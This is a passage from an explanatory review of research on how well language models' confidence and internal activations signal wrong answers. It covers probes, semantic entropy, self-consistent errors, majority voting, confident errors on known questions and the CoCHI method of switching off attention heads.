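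A probe at the end of the network might simply pick up the option probabilities, which the model computes from the same activations, so Yax and colleagues retrained everything with the probe in the middle of the network. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. On the academic and medical tests, confidence still tracked consistency more closely than accuracy, by about as much as before. In arithmetic, where confidence had tracked accuracy more closely, the difference fell from 0.27 to 0.02. Information about consistency is therefore available well before the model's output, while tracking accuracy seems to depend on later layers.

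### Whether a model can detect a firmly held false belief

Yax and colleagues explain these results by the evidence a model can use to judge its own answers. Training text contains mistakes, so a model can learn a falsehood as firmly as a truth, and both may then produce the same internal signal. Consistency is the best general evidence the model has about whether it is right, but its answers are just as consistent when it has firmly learned a falsehood. They conclude that errors made with high consistency "may not be detectable from the inside".

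They call the use of consistency "first-person" metacognition because it depends on the model's own state. Accuracy tracking is "third-person" because the network learns from examples to predict where the model goes wrong, as a teacher might after marking hundreds of a pupil's sums. They also argue informally that a finite system might lack the capacity to store a complete description of the limits of its knowledge, since it would also have to describe that description. This argument applies only to perfect self-knowledge, though, and a useful ranking would be enough for an overseer.

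The paper's arithmetic result limits its main argument. After training on the outcomes of similar sums, the networks could use their internal states to identify sums they consistently got wrong. The remaining claim is that a model's internal state contains no general mark of falsehood that the model can learn to detect on one topic and then use on another.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in an earlier paper, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They divided the factual errors of two small models into two kinds. Some come from a strong association with the subject of the question. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Others are guesses about people or things the model has learned little about. To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of information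 from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output changed. They counted an error as driven by association if the output changed more than it did for the average correct answer.

Probes separated the guesses from correct answers well, with AUROCs from 0.81 to 0.93. For the association-driven errors, the AUROCs were only 0.57 to 0.69, though the highest was still better than chance, so the activations did contain some sign of these errors. The probability of the answer did no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.49. The researchers also trained one of the models to decline questions. It learned to refuse 82% of the questions it would have guessed at, but when they trained it on association-driven errors instead, it refused only 33% of new ones. These errors made up about a sixth of that model's mistakes and were most common for well-known subjects, where a user has the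 least reason to doubt the answer.

Other studies find that a model's own activations add a little information about whether its answers are correct. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) compared probes on a model's own activations with probes on a different model's activations for the same question. On ordinary test sets, the other model's activations usually predicted the first model's errors just as well, since models tend to fail on the same questions. On questions that only one of the two models got right, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that adding internal activations to a detector based on outputs raised its AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.03 for one model and 0.06 for another. In *Geometry of Confabulation and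 Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations predicted correctness at most about three percentage points better than features of the question did.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained on trivia questions also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, though not on mathematical word problems. This seems to contradict the finding that accuracy tracking stays local, but a probe that had learned to detect consistency would transfer in the same way. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) supports that explanation. Its probes, trained to predict semantic entropy (the spread of a model's sampled answers over different meanings), found errors on new tasks better than probes trained on accuracy. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), the AUROC of accuracy probes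 on internal activations fell by about 0.30 when the probes were applied to a new dataset.

The rise from 0.04 to 0.73 is the study's least secure number, because the first figure comes from percentages that the models wrote and the second from a trained probe. The models also got the question as raw text, without the chat format that many of them were trained on, which may have made the written percentages worse. The study did not train a probe on the unmodified models, which would have shown how much of the gain came from changing the method. The comparison between accuracy and consistency does not have this problem because it uses the trained confidence throughout.

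Size is a more serious limit. All ten models are small, and Yax and colleagues stored their weights in a compressed 4-bit form to save memory. Larger models may represent their own competence more clearly. Of the six models Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested, the 70-billion-parameter one gave the strongest and most consistent results. But Ashuach and colleagues found the same overall pattern in a 32-billion-parameter model as in their smaller ones.

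The lack of written reasoning matters most for the argument about whether a model can detect its own errors. The experiment covers only what a network can detect in a single pass, before it has an answer to examine. A model that reliably picks the wrong product when it must answer at once might get the right one by working through the multiplication, and the conflict between the two answers would be a reason for doubt. Reasoning gives a model more chances to catch an error, but it is less likely to help when the model has firmly learned a false fact and would repeat it.

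### Confidence as readiness to commit

The written percentages that did so badly before training are the kind of confidence most users see. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examined what such statements measure in models without special calibration training. Kumaran, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had each model answer a question and then, in a separate request, state its confidence in that answer. A third request asked the model whether to show the answer to a user or abstain by saying "I don't know". The first two requests did not mention this choice.

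On average, the models' stated confidence better predicted whether they would later commit to an answer or withhold it than whether the answer was right. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format, its AUROC on the same answers averaged 0.16 higher for commitment than for correctness. For calibrated token probabilities, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero. In the four models that answered without reasoning, token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

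A gap like this could arise trivially. If a model withholds every answer with a stated confidence below 0.7, its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, however poorly it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the later decision (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness only at about chance (0.49). Kumaran interprets the remainder as a readiness to commit to the answer, though it might also be an error in the confidence report that carries over into the decision. Either way, it doesn't help an overseer find wrong answers.

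Kumaran also trained probes on the activations of Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, just after the answer and before the model received the request to commit or abstain. The probes predicted the coming decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but the correctness of the answer with only 0.66. Pushing the model's activations in a direction associated with low stated confidence, but not with low token probability, made it abstain more often. The probes also suggest that asking for confidence before the answer, as Yax and colleagues did, loses information, since the AUROC for correctness was just 0.53 at the end of the question, before the options.

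Commitment and output consistency are different quantities, since a model can strongly favour an option and still withhold it. Yax and colleagues nevertheless see a likeness, because both describe how the model treats its answer rather than whether the answer is true. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) later reported a related effect, after training a probe on the correctness of a model's first answers and then asking the model follow-up questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output rose when the model switched to the correct answer, but also when it kept a wrong one. The effect did not hold up on new questions in four other models, so it may occur in only a few.

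Kumaran's result also holds for models that reason before answering. Stated confidence predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and question set, with a median gap of 0.16. Token probabilities were a weaker alternative for these models, because a model that has finished reasoning gives its chosen answer a probability close to 1. Kumaran took them from an earlier point in the reasoning where possible, but stated confidence still separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities did in four of the seven combinations that allowed a comparison.

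## Models that give the same wrong answer every time

When a model writes free text, an overseer can estimate its consistency only by sampling several answers to the same question. This helps catch errors because a model that doesn't know the answer often gives different answers on different tries. But some wrong answers come back on every try, so they look as reliable as anything the model produces.

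### Voting and semantic entropy

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced majority voting as a way to raise accuracy. The method prompts a model to reason in writing before it answers, samples several lines of reasoning, and keeps the most common final answer. It improved results on all four models in the study.

Voting over repeated samples works when the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly on 40% of its tries. If the other 60% are spread evenly over six wrong values, each appears on only 10% of tries, and the right answer wins almost any large vote. If the other 60% all give the same wrong value, that value usually wins, and drawing more samples makes this more certain. *Agreement*, the share of samples that match the winner, would be higher in the second case, even though the winning answer is wrong.

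With free text, someone first has to decide which answers count as the same. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question and used a language model to put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer. If a share pₖ of the samples falls in group k, then in its simplest version

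semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

Ten answers score 0 if they all have the same meaning, 0.61 if seven share one meaning and three share another, and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten differ in meaning. A high score is a warning that the answer may be unreliable. For example, when the researchers asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one.

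Semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with about 0.69 or 0.70 for three alternatives. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect arbitrary errors, where the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They say it does not help when a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it. They also argue that arbitrary errors were one of the main kinds of error at the time, because semantic entropy detects only those and still beat methods that can detect other kinds too. Their main tests used models from 2023, such as LLaMA 2.

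### Errors that survive fifteen samples

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors that this approach leaves out. They generated a model's answer with no randomness in the choice of tokens, then drew 15 more samples with moderate randomness. They call a wrong first answer a *self-consistent error* if all 15 samples match its meaning. Some of these answers would vary with more samples, since a model that gives the same wrong answer on 90% of tries will still give it 15 times in a row about one time in five (0.9¹⁵ = 0.21).

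Researchers counted self-consistent errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer every time, in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They used science questions from the SciQ dataset and trivia questions from TriviaQA. As the models got larger, errors that varied between samples fell sharply, but self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer errors overall, but a larger share of those errors were self-consistent.

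Such errors are more common with some models and questions than with others. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B gave ten identical outputs for about 12% of its wrong answers on SQuAD, a general-knowledge dataset.

Tan and colleagues compared detection methods on two test sets with the same number of errors and the same number of right answers. One set contained only self-consistent errors and the other only varying errors. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, except in the last column, which covers four models and both datasets.

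| Method | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors | Self-consistent errors, all models and datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy fails to detect self-consistent errors almost by definition. If the samples for every such error agree, all these errors have an entropy of 0, and no right answer can score lower. Suppose 92% of the right answers also score 0 and the samples for the other 8% vary a little. The AUROC is then 0.92 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 0 = 0.46, because ties count as half and the right answers with varied samples have higher entropy than the errors.

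The other methods had a better chance of working, but token probability still did poorly, presumably because answers that a model nearly always gives tend to have a high probability. For self-evaluation, the researchers showed the model its answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability of "True" as its confidence. This method worked somewhat better on trivia than on science.

Probes did best, which qualifies the suggestion by Yax and colleagues that highly consistent errors may not be detectable from a model's internal states. A probe that detected only consistency should have done little better than semantic entropy here, but probes trained on one dataset reached AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.79 on the other. Some of that performance may come from features of the question, such as the obscurity of its subject, and a probe with an AUROC in that range would still miss many errors at any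 threshold an overseer could practically use. Tan and colleagues improved detection by adding a probe on a second model, which helped because models seldom shared these errors.

### When agreement is wrong half the time

An overseer who accepts answers with high agreement needs to know how many of them are wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured this with 265,000 samples that 53 students in a graduate computing course drew from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The students asked each question 50 times. One set of questions was GPQA Diamond, 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics with four options each.

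GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of these results, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement cases. Its majority answer was wrong in 52% of all the results, so filtering by agreement barely lowered the error rate. A developer could calibrate the score by treating "at least 80% agreement" as a confidence of 0.52, but then almost no answer would be confident enough to accept.

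The smaller GPT-4.1 mini did better on the same questions. It reached 80% agreement less often (62% of results), and 36% of those majority answers were wrong. In a separate comparison, asking mini to reason in writing cut the error rate among its high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%.

The 48% figure may be unreliable because the students wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and did not record which version of each model they used. Ding repeated the comparison with a known version, on 48 questions with 20 samples each. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than mini's did (0.89 against 0.82 on average) and were no more accurate, but the sample was too small to confirm that agreement was a worse guide to correctness for GPT-4.1 than for mini. Some questions also appear to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer key, so a model may have repeated a right answer that was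 marked wrong.

Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's majority accuracy fell from 46% to 39% and mini's from 50% to 29%. Across three orders, the content of GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same on only 56% of questions, and mini's on only 35%. Both models also chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. A model can therefore repeat the same letter 50 times without having a stable answer to the question, and an overseer could expose many such cases with little effort by shuffling the options between samples.

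GPT-4.1 is an old model without a separate reasoning mode. Ding also ran a rougher test on three newer Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 questions. Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those, compared with 20% for the cheaper Sonnet 4.6. Agreement was still useful for saving computation, since a rule that stopped sampling once a consensus formed used 60% fewer samples on average without increasing majority errors.

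Majority voting can make a wrong answer more likely on questions this hard. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per GPQA question from two small models and compared a majority vote with a single sample. Voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote of 64 samples is right less than 1% of the time. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen, because voting helped a lot on a smaller number of questions.

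Bahuguna could not use agreement among a model's answers to decide which questions to settle by majority vote. On the group of questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's majority answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right 28.6% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing and lower than on the questions where its answers agreed least.

Bahuguna also examined the samples from Qwen that disagreed with the majority. Even in these samples, the model typically gave its chosen letter a probability more than 700 million times that of the next option when writing its answer. By then, the written reasoning had already determined the answer. Token probability differed slightly between right and wrong samples across different questions, but it did not separate them within the same question, as would be needed to improve a vote.

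### Switching reasoning on and off

Reasoning models usually differ from other models in training data, size and other ways, so comparing the two kinds cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, September 2026) avoided this problem by using Qwen3, an open model family in which written reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. The study tested Qwen3 at 8 and 32 billion parameters, with reasoning on and off, and added four other models. Each of the eight configurations answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples, half of them from Qwen3.

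Althoubi measured how often wrong answers coincide. If n samples for a question are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, the *collision index* is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

The index is the probability that two wrong samples, drawn at random without replacement, give the same answer. Suppose six of the eight samples are wrong, with four giving one wrong answer and two giving another. The index is then (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 14/30 ≈ 0.47. It would be 1 if all six agreed and 0 if all six differed.

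The table shows the average over all questions with at least two wrong samples. MATH-500, AIME and AMC contain math problems with open answers. GPQA Diamond is multiple-choice with four options per question, and MMLU-Pro, a general academic benchmark, has ten.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
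| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024 for independent comparisons, but these ten are not fully independent because they come from two models. The errors were far from random even without reasoning. Both models had an index above 0.6, while wrong answers spread evenly over the three wrong options of a GPQA question would give about 0.33.

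With reasoning on, the models made fewer errors, so the remaining ones came from a different and probably harder set of questions, which may bias the comparison. Althoubi therefore repeated it on questions that each model got wrong at least twice both with reasoning on and with it off. The index rose in all nine comparisons with enough questions, by a median of 0.12, about as much as before. Most of the nine increases are uncertain individually, with confidence intervals that include zero, so the evidence is that all nine were in the same direction.

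A vote can generally go wrong only when fewer than half the samples are right. Reasoning also reduced the share of such questions, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. The reduction was largest on competition mathematics and smallest on GPQA, where the share for the 8B model fell from 47.0% to 33.9%. With reasoning on, an overseer therefore has fewer errors to find, but two wrong answers to the same question are more likely to match.

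Agreement became a slightly worse guide as a result. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.87 with reasoning off to 0.81 with it on for the 8B model, and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the 32B model. The drop did not appear on every benchmark, and it disappeared when Althoubi compared all four reasoning configurations with the other four.

Some of the weakness on multiple-choice questions has a simpler cause, which is that a lucky guess looks like an unlucky one. Suppose a model has accuracy a on questions where guessing succeeds with probability c, and that it either knows an answer or guesses evenly. It then knows a fraction K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the answers, and no signal from its own output can have an AUROC above

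K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a.

Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of the GPQA questions correctly, so under this assumption it knew about 18% of the answers and got more than half of its correct ones by luck. Its agreement was 0.605, below the cap of 0.735. All sixteen multiple-choice results fell below their caps, so guessing explains only part of the shortfall.

Althoubi tested whether giving confident samples more weight improves the vote, using seven weighting methods based on signals such as token probability, answer length and the number of hedging words. Across every combination of model and benchmark, none of the 280 results was significantly better than plain majority voting after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. This is unsurprising when errors are concentrated,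 because if seven of eight samples give the same wrong answer, the eighth needs more weight than the other seven together to outvote them.

When Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals to predict whether the 8B model's answers were correct, a high probability for the answer tokens counted in favour of the answer with reasoning off but against it with reasoning on. The sign of the answer-probability signal depends on the other five signals, and it did not reverse in the 32B model. Still, the reversal in the 8B model is consistent with Bahuguna's samples, in which the answer's probability mostly reflects how firmly the preceding reasoning had settled on that answer.

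Althoubi withdrew a claim from an earlier version of the paper that voting helped models without reasoning three times as much as reasoning models. Moving from one sample to eight had raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 3.5 points for models without reasoning and 1.1 points for reasoning models, but the reasoning models were already about 96% accurate and had less room to improve. Both groups closed about a quarter of their gap to perfect accuracy. Althoubi also withdrew a measure based on the share of questions that every sample got wrong, because it too depends on a model's overall accuracy. That dependence is why the share would have interested an overseer, since it reflects both the benefit of fewer errors and the drawback of more concentrated ones.

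### Why a model settles on one wrong answer

The concentration of errors can explain only part of Bahuguna's finding that agreement fails, though Althoubi presents it as the missing explanation. Bahuguna's two models had no reasoning mode, and neither did GPT-4.1 or the models in which Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors. Something earlier must make a model settle on one wrong answer, and the two main candidates are its training text and reinforcement learning.

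The best controlled evidence concerns training text. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes, including birth date, university and employer, and trained small language models on their biographies. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, which the researchers varied, and otherwise the attribute was random. As ρ rose, token-based measures and probes became worse at detecting false answers. Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well at high ρ. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

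These biographies contained no false statements. A model can therefore become firmly wrong by applying a real pattern to a person who is an exception, even if it never learned anyone's misconception. These errors resemble the association-driven ones that Cheang and colleagues found.

Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in larger models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, using questions from SimpleQA. They measured how often the names in a question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as the names in the model's most common answer. The more often the names appeared together, the more often the models repeated their answer and the higher they rated their confidence. In two open models, most error detectors did barely better than chance on the questions whose names appeared together most often. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's, because questions about closely linked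 names may also differ in other ways.

Reinforcement learning, which makes token probabilities more extreme, could also make a model's answers less varied. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after this training. They cut off correct solutions to competition problems at 200 points, had each model continue 128 times from each point, and grouped the continuations by meaning. After reinforcement learning, Gemma-3-12B produced about eight fewer distinct continuations per point and Qwen3-8B about two fewer.

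The narrowing was starker in a maze experiment. Reinforcement learning raised the share of mazes that Qwen3-8B solved from 7.6% to 13.0%. But when the researchers blocked moves into walls, the model solved 62.6% before training and only 39.2% after, apparently because the trained model explored fewer of the legal routes. Even so, reinforcement learning also made models better at backing out of dead ends and at recovering from a misleading step in a mathematical argument, which should help them abandon some wrong answers.

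Saha and colleagues' mathematics experiment took its starting points only from correct solutions, so it does not establish that wrong answers also become less varied. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that as reinforcement learning makes a model's answers to the training questions it has solved less varied, the same happens to its answers to unsolved questions, where it has no right answer to converge on.

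In a more extreme test, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) rewarded a model for agreeing with its own majority vote on 32 problems where almost every initial majority was wrong. After 100 steps, the model agreed with itself more and its majority answers on those problems were still wrong, but its results on two other mathematics benchmarks had improved. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) suggests that this happens because each training step combines many problems, and the errors in their majority votes partly cancel out. In its training runs, majority answers to problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right about three times as often as they would from resampling alone. Reinforcement learning therefore entrenches some wrong answers and corrects others, but none of these studies counted both for a model trained in the ordinary way.

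Comparing Qwen3 with reasoning on and off also cannot show whether reinforcement learning raises the collision index. Both settings use the same weights, produced by the same reinforcement learning, so the rise in the index comes from what the model does while it reasons. But training may still have shaped how it reasons.

If errors stay hidden because a model's answers vary too little, training it to vary them more might expose those errors. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* trains a model on several differently worded answers to each question, in the hope that it will then contradict itself more often when it is unsure. But a model that has firmly learned a falsehood might just word it in more ways, and semantic entropy would still be 0.

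## Confident wrong answers from models that know the right one

A model that can answer a question correctly can still confidently give a wrong answer when the text around the question changes. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, February 2025) reported such errors in small open models, and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, October 2025) extended the work. When the models got a question wrong despite knowing the answer, they were highly confident in 9% to 43% of cases, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of confidence.

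### Two axes, four kinds of error

*HACK* sorts wrong answers by whether the model has the knowledge to answer correctly and by how confident it is.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model does not know it | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The name "uninformed guess" is slightly misleading, because the category also includes falsehoods that a model has firmly learned. Both studies focus on certainty misalignment.

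### Testing what a model knows

Simhi and colleagues ran their main experiments on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with questions from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. They gave each model three worked examples and then had it answer each question six times, once with no randomness and five times with some. They counted an answer as known if all six attempts matched the answer key exactly and as unknown if none did, and they set aside the rest, fewer than 6% of questions. For each model, about two thirds of the TriviaQA answers and about a third of the Natural Questions answers counted as known.

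They then asked the known questions again with different introductions. Some told the model to be accurate, and others imitated a particular kind of person asking for help. One, written with deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students who only needed to pass a test. Most of these prompts resemble ordinary use more than deliberate attacks on a model. The models got 4% to 6% of the known questions from TriviaQA wrong, and 7% to 14% of those from Natural Questions.

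Even asking a model to be accurate could cause an error. Mistral correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean in the first test, but put it in the Pacific when the prompt asked for replies grounded in facts. The new prompts also contained one worked example instead of three, so the new wording may not explain every failure.

### Where high confidence begins

The researchers measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the confidence threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, counting each wrong answer above it and each right answer below it as one mistake.

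They set the threshold using equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes it stricter. In one test, Mistral gave about 27 right answers for every wrong one. Suppose raising the threshold would move 30% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones below it. With equal numbers, this corrects three misclassified answers for each new one it creates, so the threshold rises. At 27 to 1, it creates nine misclassified answers for each one it corrects, so the threshold stays low and more wrong answers count as confident.

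In one example from *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, knew that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen chloride. But when the question came after a message from a child who wanted help with a school project, the model answered "hydrogen gas" with a probability of 0.98. The semantic entropy was practically 0, so an overseer who sampled more answers to this prompt would have seen the same mistake again.

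The answer key is less convincing for some of the other published examples. It marks "Molly Parker" as wrong for the actor who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, although she played that role in the 2018 remake, and "species richness" as wrong for the term meaning the number of species in an area. Mislabelled right answers like these would inflate the share of confident errors, since right answers tend to have high confidence. When Simhi and colleagues checked 40 supposed errors by hand for *HACK*, they found one that was essentially correct. At that rate, mislabelling would explain only a small part of the result, though 40 is a small sample.

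### How common the confident errors are

The table gives the share of errors on known questions that were above the threshold. In each cell, the first figure is for TriviaQA and the second for Natural Questions.

| Model | Token probability | Gap to next token | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 18%, 40% | 18%, 42% | 11%, 20% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 22%, 29% | 22%, 27% | 23%, 31% |
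| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 25%, 29% | 23%, 29% | 21%, 24% |

These are shares of errors, not of all answers. With the school-project prompt, Mistral-7B got 691 known TriviaQA questions wrong and 18,916 right. About 20% of the errors were above the threshold, or roughly 140, which is 0.7% of its answers to known questions.

The threshold in that test was also only 0.5, and few overseers would accept an answer at that probability without checking it. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral is more worrying, because it gave about 20% of its errors a probability of at least 0.9. The larger Gemma-2-27B was as confident in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so.

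The models in both studies are now old, but confident errors remain common in newer ones. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested how well models judge whether a text contains unsupported claims. GPT-6 Sol made 69% of its errors at a confidence of 0.9 or more. It was that confident in 88% of its decisions, so these decisions were only about a fifth less likely to be wrong than its average decision. The test did not show whether the model knew the right answers.

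### Whether the same questions fail again

Confident errors seem to recur on the same questions across prompts more often than they would by chance. Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors under pairs of prompts by dividing the number of questions in both sets by the number in at least one. On Natural Questions, this overlap averaged between 13% and 41%, depending on the model and measure, compared with 4% to 14% for randomly chosen errors.

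The confident errors are therefore not just noise, but their consistency is less distinctive than this comparison suggests. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, the least confident errors also overlapped more than expected by chance. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the overlap was 29% for the least confident errors and 35% for the most confident. The overlap may partly arise because a model's confidence on a question changes little from one prompt to another.

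The same numbers are fairly encouraging for an overseer. If two sets of errors are the same size, an overlap of 13% means that 23% of the confident errors under one prompt recur under the other, and an overlap of 41% means that 58% do. The rest become correct or less confident, so asking the question again in a different setting would expose many of them, while sampling the same prompt repeatedly would not.

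### Steering and abstaining

If a model already has the right answer, changing its internal activations might lead it to give that answer. *HACK* tested this by *steering* 48 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. The researchers subtracted the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right answers, then added five times the difference to the activations while the model was answering.

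Steering corrected 7% to 23% of the errors on known questions, but only 2% to 7% of those on unknown ones. Steering gives the model no new facts, so this difference supports the distinction between the two groups. The researchers did not separate confident errors from hesitant ones in this test, so the results do not show how well steering corrects the confident ones.

Applying steering to every answer would also be risky. For Mistral on TriviaQA with the realistic prompts, steering corrected 18.5% of the errors on known questions but spoiled 2.6% of the right answers. Without steering, the model got only about 5% of the known questions wrong. Steering all of its answers to them would therefore correct about 0.9% of the answers and spoil about 2.5%.

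Another approach is to withhold doubtful answers. Simhi and colleagues measured the share of confident errors that each method of doing this caught. Methods based on confidence performed well on errors in general but much worse on the confident ones, partly because the researchers had selected those errors for their high confidence. Prompting the model to reflect on its answer worked worst.

Probes on the model's activations lost little of their accuracy on confident errors. Training a probe on more confident errors improved on the existing methods by another 1% to 5%. A probe trained with one style of prompt worked almost as well on the others. But a probe only indicates that an answer may be wrong, so someone still has to find the right one.

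### Switching off attention heads

In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the source of overconfident errors from the network. Their method, CoCHI, permanently switches off a few attention heads. It does not test whether the model knows the right answer, so it targets false beliefs as well as lapses.

CoCHI sorts a model's answers to multiple-choice questions into four classes by whether they are right and whether their confidence is at least 0.5. It uses at most ten examples from each class. Every attention head gets a gate, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies its output. For each class, CoCHI tunes the gates so that the model keeps giving the same answers, once with pressure to close the gates and once with pressure to keep them open. If a head's gate stays open both times, CoCHI counts the head as supporting that class of answer.

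CoCHI considers removing the heads that support confident wrong answers and the heads that do not support confident right ones. It ranks them by their gate values and sets the output of the top few to zero for every question. Ren and colleagues chose the number of heads that gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) while lowering accuracy by at most 1%. That number was ten for Llama-3.1-8B and eight for both Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

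The table compares CoCHI on Llama with temperature scaling, the single-number rescaling that Guo and colleagues used, which leaves the original model's accuracy unchanged.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, temperature scaling | Accuracy, CoCHI | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CoCHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general academic) | 60% | 61% | 0.057 | 0.049 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 58% | 58% | 0.056 | 0.037 |
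| OpenBookQA (science) | 68% | 67% | 0.062 | 0.052 |
| MedQA-USMLE (medicine) | 74% | 73% | 0.120 | 0.096 |
| SciQ (science) | 88% | 90% | 0.035 | 0.033 |

Calibration improved on all five benchmarks with little change in accuracy, and Gemma's ECE also fell on all five. Some of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The gain on MMLU depended on the threshold Ren and colleagues set for high confidence. When they set it at 0.9, closer to a level at which people might stop checking, CoCHI's ECE was 0.070, worse than temperature scaling's.

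CoCHI had a small effect on confident errors. The ECE of a group of wrong answers is their average confidence, because their accuracy is zero. CoCHI lowered this average on every benchmark, but by less than it lowered the ECE of right answers with low confidence. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from making the model more confident when it was right. Ren and colleagues do not report AUROC, which would show whether an overseer could separate right answers from wrong ones more easily.

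Another of their tests casts doubt on the idea that particular heads cause overconfidence. Switching off all the heads that supported confident wrong answers reduced accuracy on MMLU to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads reduced accuracy about as much. The heads that support confident errors also seem to support much of the model's ordinary processing.

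### What counts as knowing

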